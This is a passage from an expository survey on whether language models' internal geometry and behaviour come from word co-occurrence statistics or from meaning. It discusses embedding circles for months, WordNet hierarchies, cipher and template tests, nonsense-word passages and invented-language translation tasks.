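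That assumption gives a formula for the embeddings. Each coordinate is a sine or cosine wave over the year. If co-occurrence decays exponentially, a wave with wavenumber k has an amplitude proportional to √(2σ / (1 + σ²k²)), where a larger σ means slower decay. Slower waves therefore have larger amplitudes. The sine and cosine that complete one cycle a year are the two main coordinates, and they form the circle. The next pair completes two cycles and bends the circle into a saddle. Earlier researchers had noticed this saddle in language models but had not explained it.

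Historical years have a beginning and an end, so the theory predicts an open, rippled curve. The Wikipedia embeddings for 1700 to 2020 follow this curve, except for kinks at the two World Wars, which Wikipedia covers in a disproportionate number of articles. For the 48 contiguous US states, the researchers built a synthetic table in which co-occurrence depends only on the distance between the states' centres. Its leading eigenvectors vary gradually across the map, as do those of the real embeddings. These wave patterns also explain why a simple linear formula can recover dates and coordinates from such embeddings.

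Karkada and colleagues recorded the activations of the large model in the comparison, Gemma 2 2B (an open Google model with two billion parameters), for prompts such as "The month of the year is January". They found the circle for months, the open curve for years and similar maps for states. An embedding model called EmbeddingGemma gave similar maps. The match in shape is impressive for a theory with no attention or layers, but the formula usually gets the absolute size of the waves wrong. This is partly because it relies on M* having no negative eigenvalues, while the Wikipedia table has about as many negative as positive ones.

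Some of Gemma's geometry reflects how text is split into tokens rather than time or place. The model reads years digit by digit, so its activations for 1735, 1835 and 1935 resemble one another. Among the states, the strongest pattern separated two-token names, such as "New York", from the rest, and the researchers left it out of their maps. Any surface rules in these activations would most likely appear in patterns like these.

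A table of word counts can't separate the month "May" from the verb "may". In the 17-million-word Wikipedia extract that *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) uses, "may" occurs 19,115 times, about six times as often as any other month, because it is mostly a verb. Counting only the cases next to a number or another month keeps 16.4% of them and raises the cosine similarity between predicted and actual month vectors from 0.90 to 0.96. The circle is still imperfect, with eigenvalues of 2.17 and 1.59. Perfect symmetry would make them equal, as in the seasons example.

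Gemma 2 2B needs no such filter. Its representation of May stays off the circle at every layer when the input is the single token "May", but moves closer to the circle from layer to layer when the input is "The month of the year is May". A static embedding cannot make this correction because it has one row for both uses of the word. The correction does not require much understanding, though, since a surface rule could use the words "month of the year" as a cue.

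### Why the circle survives deletion

Months can form a circle even without data on how often they appear together, as in "between March and April". Karkada and colleagues set every month–month entry of M* to zero, the value for words that co-occur only as often as chance predicts. Their abstract describes this as removing all sentences in which two months co-occur. They then computed 1,000-dimensional embeddings for all 25,000 words. The months still formed a circle in the right order, and the dot products of their embeddings were close to the original month–month entries.

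The information survives in the rest of the vocabulary. "Ski" appears near "December" more often than near "August", and with "beach" it is the other way round. Behind all these counts is a latent variable, an unstated quantity that influences which words appear in a text. Here it is the time of year, t. In the researchers' model, each seasonal word i has a peak date t_i, and its probability at time t is

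P(i | t) = P_i [1 + g(t − t_i)],

where g is a bump centred on zero. If the words in a window depend on one another only through the date, averaging over the year gives

P_ij = P_i P_j [1 + K(t_i − t_j)],

where K measures how far the two words' bumps overlap. So every pair of seasonal words carries some evidence about when in the year both belong.

Extending the invented example shows how this restores deleted values. If each season gets nine more words that behave exactly as its name does (such as "snow" and "ski" for winter), there are 40 words and 1,600 entries. With the 16 entries among the four season names set to zero, the best embedding with four coordinates still gives each name a dot product of 0.83 with itself, 0.33 with its neighbours and 0.08 with its opposite. Those are the deleted values of 1.0, 0.4 and 0.1, shrunk by 17%. The circle's radius drops from 0.67 to 0.61. Four coordinates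 can't fit both the pattern in the other 1,584 entries and the 16 zeros, so the best embedding mostly keeps the pattern. With 99 extra words per season, it would recover 98% of each deleted value.

Karkada and colleagues prove the general version. The eigenvalues for seasonality, and the gaps between them, grow in proportion to the number of seasonal words, while the number of month–month entries stays at 144 at any vocabulary size. With enough seasonal words, deleting those entries therefore barely changes the leading eigenvectors. In practice, very few seasonal words are needed. A table of the twelve months and ten strongly seasonal words gave the months in the right order even with the month–month entries set to zero. Using the number words "one" to "seventeen", which have no season, in place of the seasonal words did not recover the order.

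Researchers had already found that analogies also survive deletion. After they removed every sentence containing both "king" and "queen", king − man + woman still led to queen. Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025) trace this arithmetic to the leading eigenvectors of the co-occurrence matrix. In their account, the latent variables are two-valued attributes such as gender and royalty, rather than the date.

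These results refute one surface rule, that months sit near each other because their names appear in the same sentences. They are still consistent with the wider claim that the geometry comes from co-occurrence, because other co-occurrences restore the circle. But the remaining rule is much less superficial, since it draws on hundreds of words whose only common feature is that their use follows the calendar.

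### Trees of categories

Kinds of things form a tree, in which an owl is a bird and a bird is an animal. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, extend the theory to these "is-a" relations. They take the tree from WordNet, a hand-built database that links specific English words to more general ones. They first observe that, in text, the average entry in M* for two words falls roughly exponentially with their distance in the tree.

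For a tree in which every category has two subcategories, they prove that each eigenvector can either treat words at the same level alike or contrast the two branches below a single node, because swapping those branches leaves all distances unchanged. The leading eigenvector gives all words the same sign. Among the contrasts, the broadest have the largest eigenvalues. For example, if the words are organism, plant, animal, flower, tree, bird and fish, and M* equals 1.967 e^(−1.235 d) at distance d (the curve Nava and Wyart fitted), the contrast between plants and animals has an eigenvalue of about 2.7, while the contrasts between flower and tree and between bird and fish have 1.8 each. An embedding with few coordinates would therefore separate plants from animals before it separated birds from fish.

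The theory was tested on trees of 15 words sampled from WordNet, with up to 5,000 trees for each starting word. The agreement score compares the k leading directions in the theory with those in the real vectors, and equals 1 if the two sets span the same space. Word2vec-style embeddings scored well above a shuffled-word baseline for organisms and kinds of cognition, and across the other starting words.

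Gemma 2B did too. Nava and Wyart took its vectors from the unembedding, the table of weights that turns the last layer's activation into scores. The table holds one vector per token, and a token's score is the dot product of that vector with the activation. Like a static embedding, each vector is the same in every sentence, and the researchers left out ambiguous words. Their result is therefore about how the model stores its vocabulary, and it is little evidence of what the model computes when it reads a sentence.

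*Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to distinguish a model's activations from its unembedding, the table that turns activations into words. In Pythia, a family of open models with published training checkpoints, WordNet categories became decodable from the unembedding between 0.4% and 1.1% of the way through training. At an early checkpoint, Pythia-1B gave "is" a higher probability than "are" after "The keys to the cabinet". When the researchers combined that same activation with the unembedding from the end of training, "are" became more likely. The activation already contained the information that the subject was plural, but the early unembedding could not yet turn that information into the correct verb.

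Nava and Wyart also caution against inferring purpose from geometry. Earlier researchers had argued that the step from "animal" to "bird" should be perpendicular to the vector for "animal", so that a model can change the kind of animal without making it any less of an animal, and they found roughly this pattern in Gemma. Nava and Wyart found nearly the same pattern in vectors computed from their fitted co-occurrence curve alone, so its presence can't show that a model has a special mechanism for hierarchies. They also conclude that such organisation may be useful for function but "is not driven by it", which goes further than their evidence. Training keeps whatever helps to predict text, and a geometry that reflects which words appear together does help, so the statistical and functional explanations can both be true.

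Nobody has proved that a full-size language model must inherit the eigenvectors of M*. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) extends the factorisation analysis from word2vec to a simplified next-token predictor, in which concepts again appear as principal components of the training statistics. For transformers with attention, the evidence is still that the predicted shapes resemble the measured ones.

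### How many co-occurrences a relation needs

Word counts also have a measurable effect on how models represent facts that pair particular words, such as a country and its capital. In 2025, researchers published a study of 25 factual relations, including this one, in two OLMo models and GPT-J, all of which have public training texts. For each relation, they looked for a single linear map (one matrix and one added vector) that turns the model's activation for a subject into its activation for the object. They fitted each map on eight examples.

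The researchers edited activations to test whether the model uses this structure. For example, they could use the map for musicians and instruments to change the activation for Miles Davis so that the model should name the guitar instead of the trumpet. A relation's causality score is the share of such edits that work. This score had a correlation of 0.82 with the number of times a subject and its object appeared together in training, averaged over the pairs in the relation. The correlation was lower for how often the subject (0.66) or the object (0.59) appeared on its own.

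Above a certain average number of co-occurrences, relations tended to have causality scores above 0.9, whether the model was early or late in training:

| Model | Average co-occurrences needed |
|---|---|
| GPT-J (6 billion parameters) | 1,097 |
| OLMo-7B | 1,998 |
| OLMo-1B | 4,447 |

The smallest model needed the most exposure, although three models are too few to establish a trend. The researchers could also work backward, using the quality of the maps and the model's probabilities to estimate how often an object's name occurred in the training text. About 70% of these estimates were within a factor of ten. Estimates of how often the subject and object occurred together were barely better than guessing the average.

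A single map that works across a whole relation is the opposite of a list of memorised pairs, so the internal structure's close dependence on frequency doesn't count in the critics' favour. Frequency here predicts when a model starts to handle a relation uniformly. Rare relations may be the ones that models handle more like lists. In the relation between stars and their constellations, for example, subject and object appeared together only about 21 times on average. With a few examples in the prompt, OLMo-7B answered 84% of these questions correctly, but the causality score was 44%, so no single map accounted for many of its correct answers.

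Counting pairs can't show that the co-occurrences caused the learning, because common relations may also be simpler or appear in clearer sentences. In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) tested causation by changing the training text. They found facts that OLMo 2 models had first learned during a particular stretch of training. They then went back to the checkpoint before that stretch and repeated it without the documents containing both a fact's subject and its object. They ran each condition five times because even identical runs differ slightly.

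Accuracy on the target facts fell, but it stayed 30.7 to 66.5 percentage points above a baseline that always picks the most common answer for the relation. When the researchers instead removed every document that mentioned either the subject or the object (17% to 44% of the text), learning stopped completely. Moving co-occurrences from the next stretch into the current one made the models learn some facts earlier, but again not all of them.

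Co-occurrence helps models learn facts, and documents that mention only one of the two terms seem to contribute as well. A model might infer a link from a chain of documents, or from terms that it represents in similar ways. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations from the possibility that earlier training data, which was left unchanged, already contained co-occurrences of the same pair. The larger intervention also removed far more text.

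A pattern's usefulness for prediction may matter as much as its frequency. *Cross-Entropy Induces Linear Representations* derives a rule for a simplified setting, in which a network with limited room preserves a direction according to its frequency in the data multiplied by its usefulness for prediction. If the rule carries over to real models, a very frequent pattern that doesn't help prediction would leave little trace in the model's internal geometry.

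### Where the counts come from

The circle, the map and the tree all follow from how often words occur together, so critics are right that the geometry comes from word counts. This doesn't settle what the geometry represents, because the counts themselves need explaining. "Ski" appears near "December" because people ski in winter, and December is a winter month where most of those people live. "Illinois" and "Indiana" presumably appear together in many sentences because the states share a border, a river and a lot of history. Nava and Wyart start from the observation that words with related meanings occur together, then derive the geometry from the resulting counts.

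A network that compresses co-occurrence counts partly recovers whatever produced them. With a thousand coordinates for each of 25,000 words, it can't store the count for every pair separately. The compact way to reproduce millions of counts is to store something like a date for each seasonal word and a location for each place name. So "it only learned co-occurrences" and "it learned the order of the months" can both describe the same vectors.

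The vectors still contain less than a grasp of the calendar. M* counts neighbours on both sides equally, so "March, April" and "April, March" add to the same entry, and reflecting the circle leaves every dot product unchanged. The table therefore records that April is next to March but not which comes first, and a model that completes "The month after March is" must have got the direction from word order. The circular shape also isn't specific to seasons. Four villages around a lake would produce the invented table if people usually mentioned each village together with its neighbours. A defender of conceptual roles would say that the links to "snow" and "harvest" distinguish the seasons from the villages, and those links are in the counts too.

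A representation that tracks meaning must have the correct structure and also change with a text's content. Static embeddings such as word2vec cannot do the latter, because they give "December" the same vector in a report on skiing in Austria and in a novel about a heatwave in Perth. This makes them a useful baseline for studying larger models. If a pattern also appears in word2vec, finding it in a language model is not evidence that the model does more than compress counts.

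Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, measured how well averages can stand in for a whole language model. For each attention head, they averaged over a corpus how much attention one token gives to another, then replaced the head's actual behaviour with that average. Early in training, this left the loss on real text unchanged in Pythia models of three sizes, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, so the critics' description is close to literally true at that stage.

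Replacing the attention heads with their averages starts to make predictions worse around the point in training when the models begin to copy patterns from earlier in the same prompt, and the gap widens as training continues. In the trained models, the averages still predict how a token's average activation moves from layer to layer, and they predict it better than a version built from co-occurrence counts. But they are averages of the model's own attention, so even this result depends on more than the corpus.

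Corpus averages are least reliable when a passage describes an unusual case. In English text, "winter" probably appears near "January" more often than near "July", because most people who write in English live north of the equator. After "It was midwinter in Sydney, in the month of", that association favours "January", even though January is midsummer there.

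## Behavioural tests that set frequency against meaning

Researchers can test whether association or content decides a model's output by giving it prompts on which the two lead to different answers, like the one about midwinter in Sydney. Ordinary text contains few such cases because the most frequent continuation is usually also the right one. In *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, Nguyen (2024) compared transformers' predictions with those of sets of rules built from counts of short word sequences in the training text. The top predictions agreed in 79% of cases on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories, and in 68% on Wikipedia.

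These figures don't show that a model relies on such counts, because a table of short strings and a model that has learned geography can both produce the name of Australia's capital. The remaining 32% of Wikipedia predictions don't prove that it relies on meaning either, because a more complicated rule about words might account for them. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter needs cases where the right answer is rare or a wrong answer is frequent.

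### Ciphers with likely and unlikely answers

A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along in the alphabet. With a shift of 13, "Stay here!" becomes "Fgnl urer!". Anyone who knows the alphabet can decode it, and the right answer doesn't depend on how likely the sentence is in English. But in *Embers of autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when they were likely English sentences and only 13% when they were unlikely ones.

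The researchers found similar effects in five models over 11 tasks. When GPT-4 had to reverse a list of words, it was right 97% of the time if the correct answer was a likely sentence and 53% of the time if it was not. The frequency of the task also mattered. GPT-4's translations into Pig Latin were right 42% of the time for the most common variant and 23% for a rare one. It also did well on ciphers that shift each letter by 13 places and poorly on those that shift by 12, which are over a hundred times less common in Internet text.

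Bayes' rule explains why this could happen. If c is the coded text and m a possible message, then

P(m | c) ∝ P(c | m) · P(m).

For a solver that applies the cipher perfectly, P(c | m) is 1 for the right message and 0 for all others, so the message's frequency makes no difference. For a solver that sometimes gets a letter wrong, P(c | m) is also above 0 for near misses. Suppose it is 0.9 for the right message and 0.1 for a near miss that is 20 times as common in English. Multiplying by relative frequency gives 0.9 for the right message and 2.0 for the near miss, so the solver chooses the near miss even though it applies the cipher fairly accurately.

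GPT-4 must have applied the cipher to some extent to score 13%, because a model that merely favoured common sentences would almost never produce the one unlikely sentence that the cipher hides. The frequency of English sentences still biased its output towards likelier answers. McCoy and colleagues claim only that unlikely cases are harder for models, not that models can't handle them. In most of their experiments, they asked for the answer without prompting the model to work through intermediate steps.

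Reasoning models write out such steps before they answer. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), McCoy, Yao and colleagues repeated some of the tests on a preview version of o1, OpenAI's first model of this kind. Its accuracy on shift ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least likely messages to 92% for the most likely. The effect of task frequency mostly disappeared. o1 formed acronyms from the first letters of words with 100% accuracy and from the second letters, a much rarer task, with 99.9%, but it used far more tokens on the second-letter version. It also did better at alphabetical order than at reverse alphabetical order when the researchers made sorting harder by starting every word with the letter "i".

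Later studies suggest that reasoning removes some of these weaknesses and reduces others. Counting was one of the tasks GPT-4 did poorly on. In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026), six models counted letters with 80.3% accuracy when reasoning was off and 99.3% when it was set to high. Two of the six, both Claude models, made no mistakes in either setting. On probability problems, *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) reports an average accuracy of 0.96 for standard exercises and 0.59 for counterintuitive ones, many of which require only elementary concepts. The drop was generally smaller for models with reasoning switched on. But people also find counterintuitive problems harder, so the frequency of the wording can't explain the whole gap.

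Models' performance on ciphers still tracks frequency in some more recent work. *All Code, No Thought* (Guo et al., 2026) found that models' ability to reason in coded text correlates with how common the code is in pretraining data. In *CipherBank* (2025), all the models, including o1 and DeepSeek-R1, often got names wrong when they decoded two of the harder ciphers. Models would make such errors if they partly guessed words from context, because the rest of a sentence seldom determines a name. Petty et al. (2026) avoided familiar material by generating new formal grammars and asking models whether strings obeyed them. Most models did well on small grammars, but all of them, including OpenAI's o3, fell to near chance on the larger ones. These grammars had up to 500 rules, so the failures may reflect size rather than novelty.

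### Sentence shape as a cue

Frequency can also attach to the shape of a sentence. If most training questions shaped like "Where is Paris located?" ask for a country, a model could learn to answer with a country whenever it meets that shape, whatever the words mean. Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, define a shape as a sequence of parts of speech, such as adverb, verb, name, verb. They illustrate their test with variants of the Paris question:

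- synonyms in the same shape: "Whereabouts is Paris situated?"
- an antonym in the same shape: "Where is Paris undefined?"
- random words in the same shape: "Quickly sit Paris clouded?"
- a paraphrase in a new shape: "Can you tell me where to find Paris?"
- a different question: "What food do they eat in Paris?"

A model that follows meaning should answer "France" only to the synonym question and the paraphrase. One that follows shape should also give that answer to the antonym question and the random words. The researchers report that a model answered "France" to the random words "Quickly sit Paris clouded?".

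For a controlled test, they fine-tuned (trained further) three sizes of OLMo 2 on 21,606 examples of facts from Wikipedia. Each kind of fact, such as a place's country or a work's genre, had a sentence template of its own. The researchers then tested each fact in its own template and in one that belonged to a different kind of fact. The table gives accuracy for the instruction-tuned versions, with the fact's own template first and the other template second:

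| Wording | 1 billion parameters | 7 billion | 13 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.93 → 0.42 | 0.92 → 0.51 | 0.94 → 0.40 |
| Synonyms | 0.91 → 0.40 | 0.91 → 0.43 | 0.93 → 0.42 |
| Antonyms | 0.90 → 0.41 | 0.90 → 0.49 | 0.93 → 0.56 |
| Random words | 0.24 → 0.25 | 0.22 → 0.27 | 0.13 → 0.24 |
| Paraphrase | 0.53 → 0.44 | 0.75 → 0.63 | 0.84 → 0.50 |

The models treated antonyms almost exactly like synonyms. Their accuracy mostly fell by 0.4 to 0.5 when the template came from another kind of fact. Larger models did better on paraphrases in the original domain but depended on the template no less than smaller ones.

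The low scores for random words limit this finding. Those sentences have the same sequence of parts of speech as the antonym sentences, so a rule based on that sequence alone would have scored about 0.9 on both, and the particular words must also have mattered. Antonyms tend to occur in the same contexts as the words they replace, and word vectors built from co-occurrence often place the two close together. The fine-tuned models may therefore have relied on both the sequence of parts of speech and familiar vocabulary. That would still be a surface rule, but not the one the experiment was designed to find.

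The training sentences also contained little meaning that the model could have used instead of their shape. The researchers kept the wording neutral to avoid giving away the topic. In one template for countries, the subject "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with" the object. Paris is associated with France, but also with the Seine and the Eiffel Tower, so only the template indicated that the answer should be a country. A person who had learned from the same examples would also have trouble when the template changed. The antonym result is harder to excuse, because a sentence that denies an association between Paris and something should not end in "France", although it is unclear what it should end in.

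Shaib and colleagues looked for the same dependence in models that they had not fine-tuned. When they switched from in-domain to "cross-domain" templates on a task of labelling the sentiment of short texts, accuracy with synonyms fell from 0.85 to 0.48 in OLMo-2-7B and from 0.69 to 0.36 in GPT-4o. However, this part of the study counts a template as cross-domain if the model got the item wrong with its original wording, so the definition itself accounts for some of the drop. On labelling entailment with in-domain templates, GPT-4o scored 0.89 when random words replaced the originals but 0.44 when synonyms did, which neither a shape rule nor a grasp of meaning would predict. The researchers call their results for GPT-4o and Llama 4 speculative because they don't know whether these models were trained on the relevant data. They did not test reasoning models.

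### Rare words and invented words

Another way to test for dependence on frequency is to keep a sentence's grammar and swap in rarer words. *FreqBLiMP* (White and Arase, 2026) did this for 67 grammatical contrasts. Each test item pairs a grammatical sentence, such as "The jockeys antagonize this reformist", with an ungrammatical one that differs in one respect, such as "The jockeys antagonize these reformist". A model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability. The median word in the rarest set was about 160 times less common than the median word in the most common set.

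Rare words made sentences much less probable, but they barely changed which sentence of a pair the models gave the higher probability. Seven base models were 75.7% to 78.6% accurate with common words, and rare words lowered their accuracy by only 0.6 to 2.6 percentage points. A rule based on the frequency of single words can't explain why accuracy fell so little.

The losses were larger where a test depends on the properties of a particular word. For example, one can write "were lugged by the gasman" but not "were lolled by the gasman", because "loll" takes no object. A model can learn agreement between "this" and a singular noun from millions of sentences, but it has to learn about "loll" from the few that contain it. Factual relations also depend on frequency, since subjects and objects must occur together many times before one linear map fits a whole relation. Neither result shows whether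 a model understands what a sentence is about, because a model can prefer the grammatical sentence without understanding it.

Invented words have no frequency, so whatever a model does with them must carry over from other words. *Derivational morphology reveals analogical generalization in large language models* (Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues, 2025) examined how GPT-J turns adjectives into nouns. English adds "-ity" to some adjectives ("available", "availability") and "-ness" to others ("selfish", "selfishness"). The researchers made up 200 adjectives, 50 for each of four adjective endings, and checked that neither the adjectives nor the nouns formed from them occurred in GPT-J's training text.

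The study compared GPT-J's choices of suffix with those of two kinds of simpler model fitted to the same text. One kind learns rules, such as "after -tive, add -ity". The other works by analogy, giving a new word the suffix that similar words in memory take. For the adjective endings "-able" and "-ish", each of which almost always takes the same suffix, the two kinds gave identical answers and matched GPT-J equally well. Their answers differed for the less regular endings "-ive" and "-ous", where the analogy model that took account of how often each word occurs matched GPT-J best.

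For the made-up word "pepulative", the rule model picks "pepulativity". Among existing nouns formed from adjectives in "-lative", those ending in "-ity" also outnumber those ending in "-ness", by 88 to 27. But for "manipulative", one of the words closest to "pepulative", the training text contains "manipulativeness" 1,544 times and "manipulativity" only 26 times. If frequent words count for more, analogy gives "pepulativeness", which GPT-J also preferred. GPT-J's choices depended on the frequencies of individual words even for the regular endings, where a learned rule should make such frequencies irrelevant.

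The critics' description fits this result well, because GPT-J's behaviour depends on stored examples and how often each occurs. But meaning couldn't have determined the choice of suffix, since "pepulativity" and "pepulativeness" would mean the same thing. Earlier work also found that analogy fully explains how people choose between these two suffixes. The result is therefore strong evidence that a model can generalise without abstract rules, but it isn't evidence that the model ignores meaning where meaning matters.

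When a word has two meanings, models can default to the more frequent one unless context points to the other. "Alex must be at school" can mean that Alex is required to be there or that the speaker has concluded Alex is there. In American English text, "must" expresses obligation and similar notions 84% of the time, and "may" expresses possibility rather than permission 83% of the time. In *Modal Sense Disambiguation in Language Models*, Başar, Matusevych and colleagues (2026) compared a model's activation at the word "must" or "may" with its average activation for each sense. Pythia 6.9B's activations for sentences without context matched the right sense in 98% of the obligation uses of "must" but only 19% of the conclusion uses. Both figures were 93% when each sentence followed one written to make the sense clear.

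A model that tracks meaning would also rely on frequency when it had no other information, so this pattern need not reflect a frequency rule that gives way to meaning when there is enough context. Pythia processes text from left to right, so at "must" its input is only "Alex must", and the more common meaning of the word is the best guess. RoBERTa, a smaller model that processes the whole sentence, scored 95% and 87% on the same isolated sentences.

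### Passages without content words

A model that relied on associations between content words should fail when those words are replaced with nonsense. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching*, tested this by replacing most nouns, verbs and other content words in ordinary English passages with random but pronounceable strings. They always used the same string for the same word, and kept the word order, endings such as "-ing", and small words such as "the" and "with". One passage begins "In the Staught Splunk, sprarb phlaint has phlol over any bredge strith's phlaint".

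Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro worked out that the passage was about federal law taking priority over state law in the United States. It also recovered the general form of an example about product labels, but wrote about cigarettes instead of medical devices. The passage came from a published paper, so the model might have seen it in training. To rule this out, the researchers also tested a sports article on the day it was published. They replaced words with nonsense but kept the numbers, and Gemini turned "dwoiseed 88 plonges for 884 spelchs" back into 88 receptions for 884 yards, a statistic from American football.

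Where the structure didn't determine the content in that translation, Gemini filled in something that sports articles often contain. The article said that a player's earlier seasons had been mediocre, but Gemini wrote that they had shown steady growth. The article also said that he had been underpaid on his old contract, but Gemini wrote that his team had put him on waivers.

A Reddit post shows how much one word can add. Its writer asked whether *ontbijtspek*, a Dutch bacon, is safe to eat raw. When researchers replaced every content word, OpenAI's o3 produced a question about the safety of the flavouring MSG in the United States. When they restored only "Netherlands", o3 wrote about a Dutch smoked beef sold next to the sandwich meats. That is close to the original, and o3 could hardly have written it without connecting the country to facts about its food.

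These examples rule out the possibility that the models work only from associations between the words on the page, because "phlaint" has none. But they don't set frequency against meaning, since the models could assume that a passage says what such passages usually say. In a more extreme version of the legal passage, the researchers replaced every content word with "BLANK", and Gemini 3 Pro still recovered the rule about federal law. Suppose the original had said that in a conflict the state law is followed and the federal law is invalidated. That part of the passage would have contained exactly the same blanks, so a model couldn't have told the two versions apart there and would probably have guessed the usual one.

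Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas present selected examples and use an embedding model to measure how similar each translation is to its original. This measure is rough, because an embedding model could well rate a text as similar when it has the right topic but reverses a detail. So it is unclear how often the language models recover what a passage says rather than just its topic.

### Rules for invented languages

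A stricter test gives the model instructions that go against the usual patterns of language. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) described invented languages in plain English and asked models to write in them or translate between them, without showing a sample of the desired output. They tested GPT-4o, Qwen3 with its reasoning mode on and off, OLMo 2, and a base version of Llama 3. Each model produced 50 outputs per task.

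The first group of tasks used letter pairs that are rare in English, such as "QX" and "ZJ". One prompt listed the pairs and asked for a story in a language made from them. A control prompt contained the same list but asked for a story in ordinary English. If models simply repeated what was in the prompt, both prompts should have produced similar shares of rare pairs. In GPT-4o's stories, the median share was 57% with the first prompt and 0.2% with the control. For Llama, the difference was too small to be reliable.

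This shows that putting a list in the prompt isn't enough to make most models use it. But the prompts also differed in what they asked for, and a model could respond to the words "in English" without understanding much else. No one can check whether a story made of rare letter pairs means anything, either.

Another group of tasks required an extra, irrelevant verb in every clause, marked with the ending "-qw". Verbs that occur close together in English usually have related meanings, so word association favours a related verb. In a second version, the prompt stressed that the extra verb should feel random and not resemble the main one. The two verbs were then less similar in all of the models, measured by the cosine similarity of their vectors. Word association can't explain this shift away from related verbs, but the instruction does. Following the instruction requires some measure of which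 verbs are related, which a table of co-occurrences could supply. The models therefore needn't have used anything deeper than word statistics, but the instruction led them to use those statistics to avoid related verbs.

The translation tasks are the most demanding. In one of them, the ending "-qw" marks the past tense in the first language and the future in the second. Word order also changes, and the second language builds family terms from time, so Mary's mother is "she-before-Mary" and John's grandfather is "he-before-before-John". A harder one uses digits and punctuation, so that the correct answer contains no characters from the prompt.

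To check that the answers were not available from training text, Zimmerman and colleagues searched eight large corpora for 19 strings from the prompts and answers. They found only one, in unrelated contexts. They also used counts of word sequences in these corpora to predict the next token. For 12 wordings of the translation prompts, the most likely next token belonged to the right answer only once, and never when they took the order of the answer into account, so a rule based on short sequences does not predict the right answers.

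The models' scores, from 0 to 1, varied widely:

| Model | Story in rare letter pairs | Translation with letters | Translation with digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, reasoning on | 0.59 | 0.38 | 0.37 |
| GPT-4o | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.14 |
| Qwen3, reasoning off | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.18 |
| OLMo 2 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| Llama 3, base | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.01 |

The translation scores combine exact matches with closeness to the answer key. With letters, every model came closer to the key than random strings did. With digits, OLMo and Llama showed no clear sign of following the rules. Qwen3 with reasoning sometimes matched the key exactly, which is very unlikely by chance with about 15 rules to combine.

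This is stronger evidence of meaning for some rules than for others. A model can convert the tense endings without knowing anything about time, because it only has to find which ending the prompt pairs with the word "past" in each language. Any other label would work as well. The family terms require more, because the prompt explains "grandfather" but not "mother", so a model has to know that a mother is female and one generation back. This knowledge is meaning in the inferential sense, and the model has to apply it when the wording is completely different.

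Unfamiliar output still hurt performance. Most models did worse with digits than with letters, although the two tasks had similar numbers of rules. Writing an ordinary story from rare letter pairs was also harder for most models than the verb tasks, even though the verb tasks, which kept English words, had more instructions. Zimmerman and colleagues suggest that models tie what they learn too closely to the word forms they learned it in. The evidence for this is thin, since they compared only five model settings and used different scores for different tasks.

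### The reply that it is all pattern matching

A sceptic can accept all of these successes and still say that the models matched patterns in sentence structure instead of vocabulary. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas agree, but they deny that this counts against the models. They draw on the linguist Adele Goldberg's theory that a language consists of constructions, which pair a form with a meaning and can be single words or whole sentence patterns. For example, the structure of "He baked her a muffin" conveys that she was to receive the muffin, although "bake" by itself has nothing to do with giving. On this theory, a model that uses sentence structure is using something that carries meaning.

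To test whether the model also uses that meaning, one could check whether it treats "He baked her a muffin" and "He baked a muffin for her" alike, but "He baked a muffin with her" differently, when it predicts who ends up with the muffin. A pattern that responds this way satisfies part of the definition of a meaning-tracking representation. If it responds only to word order, it is a surface rule, even though word order usually indicates who receives what.

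The phrase "pattern matching" doesn't separate these cases. Zimmerman and colleagues point out that everything in their study counts as pattern matching if patterns can be arbitrarily abstract. No output could then contradict the claim that models match patterns, just as none could contradict the claim that they rely on frequency in the widest sense. The pattern-matching claim becomes testable only when the sceptic says which pattern a model uses and where it should fail.

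Human errors are a better argument for Lupyan's side. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) gave 142 people and 46 language models short everyday scenes. In one, soup is on the stove, Ali turns on the stove, and the reader has to choose whether the soup gets warmer or colder. People and models both did well on this version. When the soup was on the table instead, both often failed to choose "colder". The words "soup" and "stove" suggest warmth in either scene, and people seem to have followed that association even though soup on a table cools.

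On average, people chose the expected answer 71% of the time. DeepSeek-R1 scored 90% and GPT-5.2 scored 87%. Gemma 4 12B, whose pattern of errors best matched people's, scored 61%. The similarity between models and people persisted after the researchers controlled for the frequency of three-word sequences and for how predictable the text was to GPT-2, so simple word statistics alone don't explain it.

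If people make such mistakes and still understand what soup is, then a change in a model's accuracy after a rewording doesn't prove that the model lacks understanding or follows a surface rule. But similar mistakes can have different causes, and the two most accurate models resembled people less. Some of the questions are also ambiguous, as the researchers acknowledge. A person might reasonably assume, for example, that nobody would mention the stove unless it affected the soup.

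### What outputs leave open

A model's output can refute a particular surface rule. Counts of short sequences did not lead to Qwen3's exact translations, and the frequency of English sentences can't explain how GPT-4 decoded unlikely messages. It is much harder to establish what the model did instead. Zimmerman and colleagues infer that meaning-based abstractions best explain their results, but they acknowledge that outputs can't show how a network implements these abstractions. For example, two networks could give the same translation of "Mary's mother" in different ways. One might have an internal state for "one generation back" and use it for "mother", "father" and "parent" alike, while the other might have learned a separate description for each family term and combine it with the rules in the prompt.

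Failures are just as ambiguous. When GPT-4o scored poorly on translation with digits, it might not have worked out the rules, or it might have worked them out but had trouble writing the answer in such an unusual form. Performance may again differ from competence here, and the cipher results show how frequent sentences can widen that gap.

More tests can narrow the possibilities. If a model keeps answering correctly while an experimenter varies the content and the wording independently, a surface rule must be increasingly complicated to explain its answers. But a network with billions of weights can implement complicated rules, so no number of correct answers excludes them all.

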